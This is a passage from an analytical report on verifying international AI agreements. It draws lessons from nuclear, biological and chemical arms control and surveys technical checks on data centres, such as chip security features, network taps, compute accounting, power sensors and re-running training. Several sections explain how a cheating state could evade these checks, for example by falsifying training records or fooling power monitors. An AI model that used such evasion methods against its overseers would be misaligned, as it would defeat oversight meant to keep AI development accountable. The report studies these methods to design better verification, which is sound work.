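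Chinese officials do not reject all nuclear limits. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, which imposes the same ban on every party, though neither has ratified it. But China's position on limiting arsenals resembles that of the Soviet Union in 1946, which was behind and refused a system that would have begun by locking in the American lead. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the superpowers turned to arms control after that lead had largely disappeared.

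This is discouraging for AI, because the United States has more and better chips than China. China would see an agreement to freeze each country's computing power as similar to the arms talks it has refused for years. An equal ceiling that China could reach would require the United States to cut its computing power, or at least to stop adding to it before China does. The United States rejected a similar proposal from Gromyko.

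### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic, but considers only rules on training AI with very large numbers of specialised chips, checked partly through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker asks whether the objections that states raised to nuclear inspection, mainly secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal powers and precedents, would be more serious for AI. In each case, Baker concludes that enough preparation would reduce the difficulty to one already overcome in some nuclear treaty.

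Nuclear verification offers useful comparisons for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. The IAEA, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites in most of the world, spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022. But an AI agreement could protect each side's secrets only if engineers first invented a secure way to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and that is the hard part. Negotiators could also manage each difficulty separately and still fail when they face all of them in the same negotiation.

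Critics of the analogy usually start by arguing that counting chips reveals less than counting missiles. A missile is itself the dangerous object, and an inspector with a tape measure could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by a difference of 20 centimetres. Chips can also be counted, and they may be easier to track than uranium because a few companies make nearly all the best ones. But the same chip can train both permitted and forbidden models. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no precedent for verifying what a computer has been doing. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, add that no method yet shows conclusively what a model will do, whereas all physicists interpret a neutron count the same way. States that agreed to limit chips might also shift their effort to better algorithms, much as the superpowers added warheads to their missiles after the 1972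 accords.

Large data centres are as visible from space as missile silos, but what happens inside them is harder to detect. Enriching uranium scatters particles that an inspector can pick up on a cloth, while training a model leaves no comparable trace. Nuclear inspectors still had trouble with hidden sites. Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s, doing some of the work in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The inspectors missed this work because their system concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared.

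The speed of technical change is probably the most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to go from signature to ratification. By then its limit mattered less, because more accurate missiles did not need such large warheads and designers had learned to work from smaller tests. AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so a limit on the size of a training run could become obsolete before negotiators had finished. An AI treaty would need a way to revise its limits without renegotiating the whole agreement, and each revision would give a mistrustful government a chance to leave.

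Private control of AI, which Fujimoto and Benz also stress, makes an agreement harder to negotiate because companies have lobbyists and interests of their own. But inspecting private companies has some precedent. Soviet inspectors spent years watching the gates of the rocket-motor plant in Utah, which belonged to a private company, Hercules. IAEA inspectors regularly enter privately owned nuclear plants, and Baker reports that nuclear-weapon states eased other countries' fear of losing business by accepting inspections of their own commercial reactors.

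Baker's most practical advice is to begin with a weak verification system that governments can strengthen later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspectors at medium-range missile bases before they accepted them at long-range ones. They did not have to trust each other before taking the first step. But they took 16 years to get from satellite verification under SALT I to on-site inspections in 1988, and they needed a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement enough to let inspectors in. The IAEA strengthened its own system only after Iraq had nearly defeated it. A weak verification system for AI might have to improve much faster, and before a comparable failure.

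## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. Satellites could count the missile launchers that American and Soviet negotiators were limiting at the time, but they could not distinguish a laboratory that made vaccines from one that made weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Two later attempts to check compliance through site visits failed.

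### A ban that depends on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons, but states could still own them. Members of the 1972 convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They had to destroy any existing weapons within nine months after the convention took effect in 1975.

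The ban depends on purpose because peaceful and hostile work use the same materials. A laboratory may need live anthrax to test a vaccine, for example. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, credits this purpose-based definition with keeping the convention up to date as biology advanced. But an inspector who found anthrax would have to work out what its owners meant to do with it.

A state that suspects another of violating the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Cuba requested consultations in 1997, accusing the United States of a violation. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 with a baseless claim about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

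The United States could accept a treaty without inspectors because it had already given up the weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969. His advisers thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and they didn't want American research to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Giving them up therefore made sense whatever the Soviet Union did. Moscow was refusing foreign inspectors in its other arms talks, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty. A 1969 British draft would at least have had the UN investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision too.

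The reasoning was sound for the United States. It did not apply to a government that still thought the weapons useful.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

In 1973, the year after it signed the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine agency but developed and produced biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who inspected some of its institutes, thought even Biopreparat was only a peripheral part of the programme. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes it as a respectable front that passed technology to military sites, which foreigners never got to see.

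In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced.

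By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence agencies had a large file on the Soviet programme, but their leaders did not confront Moscow until after Vladimir Pasechnik, an insider who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush then raised the programme directly with Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. A programme with tens of thousands of employees had stayed deniable for 16 years, which is a reason to doubt that a large secret AI project would soon leak.

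### Visits to each other's laboratories

Gorbachev invited American and British experts to see Biopreparat, and in January 1991 they visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew about. The governments had negotiated at length over team sizes, vaccinations and access, which gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then denied it. In Leningrad, the hosts said sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

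The Soviets asked for visits in return and saw four American sites in December 1991. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas they found dilapidated bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons, left over from the programme Nixon had ended. Alibek, who was on the team, has said the visit convinced him that the American programme was over, but Soviet officials claimed that the United States was keeping its weapons plants in reserve. Alibek moved to the United States the next year and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived their visitors in January.

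In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia formalized the visits in what became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended its offensive research and would open any non-military biological site at any time. Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

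In the next round, in 1993 and 1994, the Western teams could visit only four sites. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, they also wanted to see neighbouring organisations, but Russia defined a site by its legal boundaries, so they could do so only by giving up a visit elsewhere. They still found large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for filling weapons.

The Russians then chose to visit two American plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted them only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits had been unlikely to harm Pfizer's interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry, and he thought its reaction was one reason the United States rejected inspections seven years later. Evans Medical, a British company that the Russians suspected of making anthrax,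 had less difficulty. With government advisers present, it showed them that it had only packaged a vaccine.

Russia never opened its military sites, and its account of the Soviet programme fell well short of what the United States and Britain expected. By insisting on equal visits, it also shifted attention from its own violations to American drug companies. But the United States and Britain let the process lapse as well. Their leaders had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed, and nobody answered the Russian foreign minister's last letter on the subject, in April 1996.

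The visits produced a good deal of evidence for Pasechnik's account and led to the dismantling of some equipment at Obolensk. But they yielded no conclusive proof, and Western experts disagreed afterwards about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or finished. Both sides had agreed on "managed access", which lets a host cover or close off anything unrelated to the treaty. Kelly concluded that these rules work only with a very cooperative host, and that a host who abuses them creates new suspicion.

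### The inspection protocol

Other governments wanted inspections that would apply to every member. Government experts began studying which measures might work in 1992, and a larger group of states began negotiating a protocol to the convention in 1995. The chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a 218-page compromise text in the spring of 2001.

Each state would have had to declare the facilities most useful to someone making weapons. A new international body would have visited some of these facilities at random and made further visits to clear up questions about a declaration. A state that suspected a violation could have demanded an investigation of a particular site or an unusual outbreak of disease. During ordinary visits, the host would have controlled access and the visitors could not have taken samples.

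In *Allergic Reaction* (2001), the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg explains that the visits were meant to raise or settle suspicions so that intelligence agencies would know where to look, rather than to find proof of a violation. She cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who argued that a cheat would ideally hide behind a commercial plant, which has a legitimate reason to buy fermenters and germs. If the plant were subject to visits, the cheat would have to move to a secret site and lose this cover.

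*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) assumes about 2,500 declared facilities worldwide, of which visitors would see 3.6 percent, or 90, a year. If these were chosen at random each year, a given plant would have a 31 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years. Visitors might also find nothing, since the teams of 1991 met locked doors and cover stories even with a defector's directions.

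On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the draft protocol even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. He argued that thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could do work relevant to the convention, and that the list changed constantly. The protocol would therefore cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would take place in countries unlikely to cheat. The visits would also put business secrets at risk, because a competitor can learn how a company keeps its costs down even from the layout of a production line. They could also expose American defences against biological attack.

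Mahley added that the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not reliably show whether a country was complying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was arguing that the openness needed to prove compliance was unattainable, and that even far less openness would do harm. If he was right, better drafting could not have fixed the protocol.

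Pearson and colleagues replied that the negotiators had never meant to list every laboratory with a fermenter. Surveys suggested 30 to 50 declarable sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. Pearson and colleagues also objected that Mahley was comparing the protocol with perfect verification, when the alternative was the convention alone. Since 1986 the convention's members had exchanged information as a confidence-building measure, but the returns were patchy and nobody could follow them up.

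Rosenberg thought the American complaint that the protocol was weak was disingenuous, because American negotiators had done much to weaken it. They had insisted on exemptions for defence laboratories, opposed declarations by production plants other than vaccine makers, and kept sampling out of the visits. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the convention fully verifiable, only to make cheating harder. He had also said that the United States was confident it could protect business secrets.

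Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported three secret American biodefence projects. Officials had built a mock germ factory, built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, and planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that reportedly resisted vaccines. The Defense Department said the work was defensive and therefore legal. According to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), the United States had reportedly left the work out of its annual returns. Some critics concluded that Washington had rejected the protocol to avoid scrutiny. The projects may well have been lawful, but American inspectors would hardly have accepted the same explanation if they had found such work in Russia.

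### Whether others would have signed

The United States got most of the blame for the failure of the talks, but Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that they would have failed anyway. Russia wanted the protocol to define biological weapons and to set quantities of germs that a facility could hold without question. Ward suspected that it wanted these provisions as legal cover for a continuing programme. Russia also proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could order an investigation, and later that investigators should ignore evidence from defectors. Its delegates in Geneva repeated the story about tainted meat years after Yeltsin's admission.

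China, India, Iran and Pakistan instead wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, an informal body through which Western countries coordinate their controls on exports of biological equipment. China thus tried to use a safety agreement to loosen export controls, much as it has done in the AI talks. Ward thinks China may have wanted equipment for a weapons programme of its own, but admits that China's motives were unclear.

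Tóth's compromise did not give them what they wanted. Rosenberg points out that its article on exports contained guidelines but no firm obligations. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part accepted his text as the basis for an agreement, though not all of them would necessarily have signed it, and China was among those with serious objections. After the United States rejected the text, China became one of the keenest supporters of resuming the talks, with little risk of having to accept visits. Because the United States had refused, Russia and China did not have to reveal what they would have done.

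At a conference that November, John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the protocol would have given cheats a "safe harbor" by certifying them as compliant. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, answered that cheats would probably stay out because joining would make them more likely to be exposed. Their answer supports part of Bolton's case, since a protocol that only honest states joined would mostly inspect honest states. Still, other governments would have learned something from a state's refusal to join. On the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the delegates left without an agreement.

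### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. The United States and China both belong to it, and inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries. Both governments have therefore already accepted foreign inspection of private companies under the same rules.

| | Biological convention | Draft protocol of 2001 | Chemical convention |
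|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual returns, often missing | Compulsory for the most relevant sites | Compulsory above set quantities |
| Routine visits | None | Random, without sampling | Regular inspections |
| Investigation on demand | Through the Security Council | Of sites and unusual outbreaks | Of any site |
| Staff | A small support unit | A small inspectorate | A large inspectorate |

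Mahley said the model used for chemical weapons did not fit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so only a limited number of recognisable plants can make them in bulk, and an undeclared plant of this kind would be suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work.

By 1998 states had declared nearly 3,800 chemical plants open to inspection under the chemical convention, more than the 2,500 facilities expected under the biological protocol, so the number of sites was not the obstacle. Inspectors planned to visit only 0.1 percent of the ordinary organic chemical plants in 2000. Pearson and colleagues also note that the chemical convention exempts small quantities and that both treaties cover toxins.

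The more important difference is that germs multiply. A state that wants to fight with nerve gas needs tonnes of it, which take time to make and space to store, while a state with a vial of anthrax can grow a stockpile when it needs one. Destroying a stockpile therefore does more to disarm a state of chemical weapons than of biological ones. Several governments had also admitted to having chemical weapons, so inspectors had declared stockpiles to check, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last of these had been destroyed. When diplomats negotiated the biological convention, the United States had already announced that it would destroy its stockpile, and no other government admitted to having one.

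Politics also mattered. The chemical industry had helped design the rules for protecting its secrets, while American drug companies still remembered the Russian inspectors' visit to Pfizer. Rosenberg adds that George H. W. Bush personally pushed the Chemical Weapons Convention through and that no president did the same for the biological weapons protocol.

Even so, Congress set limits on what chemical inspectors may do in the United States. Samples may not leave the country, and the president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security. Inspectors have also failed to prevent serious violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile. The inspectorate confirmed which nerve agent was used but could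 not make Russia admit to having it.

### Geneva in 2026

Verification of compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention stayed off the official agenda for 21 years. In 2022, members set up a working group that could discuss it again, along with legally binding measures. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought rapid progress was unlikely. The group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, according to Guthrie (2025).

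By the end of August 2026, members had fully or provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text. The part on verification mostly lists what later discussions might cover, so it would not create an inspectorate. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal. The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*.

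Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system". He did not explain how the system would work. The Carnegie Endowment called the announcement unexpected, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) noted that it followed more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

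AI could help with one of Mahley's objections. A model could compare declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images for tens of thousands of sites, and update the results every day. It would be harder to determine what a laboratory's work is for, because buying a fermenter to make a vaccine leaves much the same records as buying one to make a weapon. Other governments would also have to trust whoever built the model, and a Chinese official has no more reason to believe a warning from an American model than one from the CIA.

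### What carries over to AI

By Mahley's test, training the largest AI models looks more like making chemical weapons than biological ones. It takes tens of thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so relatively few sites can do it, and inspectors would not face the endless list of laboratories that Mahley described. A large data centre that a state had failed to declare would also be suspicious in itself.

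The comparison with biology fits better once a model has been trained. Its weights can be copied like a culture from a vial, and adapting or running it takes far less computing power than training it. A state could therefore let inspectors watch its biggest data centres while secretly using a trained model for dangerous work in a small one. Inspectors also cannot count the knowledge of how to train models. Many senior directors of Biopreparat's institutes kept their jobs, which made Kelly doubt that the Russian government was committed to ending the programme. They would have kept their expertise even if they had been dismissed, as would AI researchers who stopped work under an agreement.

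Because AI is dual-use, a treaty against its dangerous uses would have to define them by purpose, as the biological convention does, and compliance would be as hard to check. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check, but it could give states the kind of protection that Ward thought Russia wanted, because anything below the limit would look innocent. The chemical convention bans every chemical held for hostile purposes and uses its lists and quantities only to decide which plants need declarations and inspections. An AI agreement could likewise ban a dangerous activity at any scale and use computing thresholds only to decide which sites to inspect.

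Commercial secrets may cause more trouble in AI than they did in biology. Drug companies were used to inspections by American and foreign health regulators, yet two visits by Russians turned them against treaty inspections for years. AI companies have less experience of inspection and would be admitting people from the country they accuse of copying their models. Evans Medical's experience suggests precautions such as rehearsing visits with friendly inspectors and having government advisers present. Starting with sites where a company has few secrets would also help, since one badly handled visit to a leading laboratory could turn the industry against the inspectorate.

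## Checking what declared data centres do

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see what they are computing. The simplest way to find out is to read the operator's code, training data and model weights, but no leading AI company would show those to a rival country. A usable check must therefore answer a narrow question, such as whether anyone trained a model above an agreed size, and reveal almost nothing else. Baker and colleagues set out in detail how a state could do this. In July 2025 they thought six largely independent methods could eventually work, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

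### What operators would declare

Baker and colleagues first separate declared compute from undeclared compute. Companies and agencies with large AI data centres would declare how many chips they own and what they used them for. Because the record of use would include code, data, weights and intermediate results, the operator would put it into a sealed system instead of handing it to the other government. The system would run agreed tests and release only the verdict.

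The inspecting state would need to know that the declared jobs ran as described and followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the declaration left out no large group of chips. Finding hidden sites requires different methods. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect hidden sites to become the hardest part of the problem as dangerous models need fewer chips.

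A careful cheat will use the method least likely to be detected. Suppose a state has a 95 percent chance of spotting a false record, but only a 30 percent chance of spotting an unrecorded job on the same chips. Its chance of catching the cheat is then about 30 percent, slightly below the one-third needed for deterrence in the Prisoner's Dilemma example.

Baker and colleagues would apply these checks only to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This spares universities and small companies but misses dangerous uses of finished models in small data centres. A state might also prove that every training run stayed below an agreed size and still have built something dangerous, because the rule itself may be inadequate.

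The six methods, which Baker and colleagues call layers, require the two governments to trust different things.

| Layer | What it examines | What the inspecting state must trust | What the inspected state must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Programs and data inside the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | That the features cannot leak data or disable the chip |
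| Devices on the cables | Data passing between chips | That no traffic goes around the device | That the device passes on only what both sides agreed |
| Power sensors and re-running | Electricity use and samples of declared jobs | That nobody has tampered with the sensors | That the computer re-running the jobs leaks nothing |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | That staff can speak safely | That staff report only violations |
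| Interviews | What staff say when questioned | That staff cannot all lie convincingly | That interviewers keep to agreed questions |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies can find | Its own agencies | Nothing, since nobody asks its permission |

### Security features in the chips

Chip makers already include some of the features these checks would need, because they protect customers from hackers. One is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed. The signed record, or certificate, might confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. The chip could also count its certificates. If the counter stood at 42 and the operator produced only 41, inspectors would know that one was missing.

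A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties put encrypted data into an agreed program and get back only the result. China could use it to test an American model for knowledge of biological weapons without showing the Americans its questions or seeing the model's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

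Security features built into chips offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this type. A government with billions to spend would be a much more capable attacker than a student. Engineers usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon after the chip is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million advanced chips would cost about $120 billion.

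Mistrust adds a further problem because the chip that does the work would also certify it. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would rely on American hardware to certify that the United States was keeping its promises. Huawei has developed its own version of Confidential Computing, but the United States would be unlikely to accept certificates from Huawei chips either.

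### Devices that read traffic between chips

The other technical methods use separate equipment. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data. A device on the cables, called a network tap, could copy a random sample of this traffic, and analysts could check whether it fits the declared job. A company other than the chip maker could build some kinds of tap, and operators could add them to existing data centres.

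A tap between individual chips would reveal the most, but it would have to handle terabytes of data a second on connections that are often proprietary and sometimes inside the chip's package. Traffic between servers is easier to reach and slower, at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, but it shows less of what the chips are doing. A tap there would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds if it stored everything, so it would have to keep only samples. It also couldn't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

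Analysts would then have to show that the traffic came from the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that would collect the evidence for this analysis. The device is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust.

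Restricting the traffic may be easier than interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest grouping chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would need to check the cabling and keep watching it, but wouldn't need to see any code. This would suit a data centre that only serves finished models, but not one that the agreement allows to train new ones.

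### Adding up the computing

Another way to look for secret work is to compare how much computing the chips could have done with how much the operator declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of that speed. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

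10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the declared jobs add up to 8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ more, or 23 percent of the total, are unexplained. That is seven or eight times as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

The operator may still be innocent. If the chips ran at only 31 percent of their top speed, they performed 8 × 10²⁴ operations in total and did no secret work. Inspectors could just as easily miss a secret job. If they assume 31 percent but the operator's engineers have quietly reached 40, the declared work will match the inspectors' estimate of the total, and the secret job will go unnoticed. Actual speeds range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of the maximum, depending on the job and the hardware.

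Inspectors who want to miss nothing will assume that operators use their chips efficiently, which makes inefficient operators look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators use their chips better. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology. Congress might object to American inspectors making Chinese data centres more productive.

Sensors can narrow the uncertainty about what a data centre is doing, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one and different jobs produce different patterns of power use. But power use also depends on the type of arithmetic, the temperature and the cooling, which makes the readings harder to interpret. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the training speed varied by 1 or 2 percent with the time of day.

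In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor of this kind, a coil that measures electric current from outside the wire. Kimpson used it to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. A statistical model learned the pattern of current during permitted work, which in this test meant sitting idle or running a finished AI model. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches in which the chip was training an AI model, including training disguised in five different ways. When the chip switched between permitted work and training, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

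The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if this rate held, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before accusing anyone. The test only required the monitor to distinguish training from other work, which is easier than distinguishing permitted training from forbidden training.

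Kimpson also found that the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle periods, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so inspectors would know something was wrong. But if the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training and still raise no alarms during permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording or make one on their own hardware.

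An agreement would need to say what happens after a suspicious result. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. A 23 percent gap would justify asking for an explanation and perhaps a focused investigation, but a government that already believed its rival was cheating might want to go straight to a shutdown or penalties.

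### Re-running parts of a job

Compute accounting assumes that the declared jobs are genuine. To check them, inspectors can repeat a small part of the work. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so inspectors can take one copy, train it on the declared data and see whether they get the next copy.

Inspectors can check a record of computing by re-running a random sample of its segments instead of all of them. If 1 percent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 chosen at random are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If the record of the 8 × 10²⁴ operations has 10,000 equal segments, re-running 300 of them takes 3 percent of the original computing. About 230 similar chips could do that in a month.

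Random samples are much worse at finding rare falsehoods. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, 300 samples have a 3 percent chance of including it, and a cheat could build a mostly genuine record that is still misleading. Baker and colleagues would add tests that need little computation, so inspectors can apply them to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. They also suggest requiring the developer to start from random weights and to use the training data in a random order that inspectors can confirm, which makes it harder to prepare a false record in advance. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and the random order doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as happens in some reinforcement learning.

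Honest results may not match exactly, because different hardware, and even the same hardware on different occasions, can produce slightly different answers. Inspectors have to allow for some difference, but not enough to hide a false segment.

Re-running a job requires access to the code, the data and the weights, so both governments need to trust the computer that does it. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster". The inspecting state would supply and operate the chips, and the inspected state would control the room around them. The inspected state's guards would search people as they leave, and metal shielding could block radio signals. The guards would also limit how much information comes out, perhaps to a single pass-or-fail result. This resembles the information barriers used to check warheads. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

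A test that reports only a single verdict protects secrets well, but it gives inspectors little information for investigating a failure. Human inspectors could investigate further if they saw intermediate results, but they would remember any secrets those results revealed. An AI system could investigate and then have its memory wiped, but both governments would first have to agree on which system to trust, and each would have reason to suspect the other's system.

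### Asking the people who do the work

Staff may know about violations that instruments miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest methods to set up quickly, because they require no new technology.

Potential whistleblowers need a safe way to report what they know. Employers can monitor computers and telephones, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state keep a secure office near the laboratory and that employees visit it regularly. If every visit lasts equally long, the employer can't tell who reported something. During a visit, an engineer could compare the employer's declaration with what they know from their own work. Someone who had worked on an undeclared model could expose it without knowing the whole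 plan. Governments could also offer whistleblowers money or asylum. The American financial regulator paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87 percent. If only ten know, the chance is 10 percent. A government that planned to cheat would therefore choose a small group of loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. The number of people a project needs may also fall as AI does more of the research.

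The calculation is too optimistic about closed societies, where fear affects everyone at once, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. The Chinese government has more power over its citizens than the American government has over employees in California, so the same whistleblower rules would probably reveal more about the United States than about China. That would make the programme easier for China to accept and less useful to the United States.

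Interviews can work even when nobody confesses, because people who are lying may contradict each other, as the staff at Koltsovo did about smallpox in 1991. To reassure the inspected side, the governments could agree on the questions in advance, and the inspecting government could hire citizens of third countries to ask them.

National intelligence agencies would look for violations with or without the other side's consent. Their findings are hard to share with third countries without exposing sources. Both governments also have good reasons to want better security for their AI models, which would make it harder to check an agreement by hacking.

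### Equipment that both sides would accept

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get in. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export controls, and the American government had said about two weeks earlier that sales could resume. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

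Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the next week that building in backdoors or remote off switches would help hackers. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function, and Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the regulator's questions may have been partly tactical. They were still reasonable, because Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May 2025 to require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips.

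A chip that reports its location could help enforce an agreement that China had signed, but China would see the same function as spying if the United States imposed it. A manufacturer's denial that its chips can spy can't settle the question. Nvidia could show Chinese experts its designs, but they would still have to confirm that the chips on sale matched them, and a competitor would have learned how Nvidia builds its products.

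Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", consider how rivals could agree on a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip and checks its use. The rivals could examine an existing design together, develop a new one jointly, or each supply a duplicate part.

The quickest option would be to use an existing open design for a security chip, such as those published by OpenTitan and similar groups. But reviewers might miss a subtle weakness. Some people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. If engineers from both countries designed the processor together, anyone who wanted an odd feature would have to justify it to the others. Aarne and Petrie think a joint design may be particularly necessary for a tamper-resistant processor, because physical defences are harder to prove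 correct than software.

Duplicating components requires the least cooperation. An American processor and a Chinese one could do the same calculation side by side, and the device would lock if their answers differed. The parts could sit in an American case inside a Chinese one, so an intruder would have to defeat both. Aarne and Petrie say the extra cost should be tolerable, for instance if security cost 10 percent of the AI chip's price instead of 5 percent. Because a mismatch locks the device, either side could also stop the other's chips by making its own processor fail.

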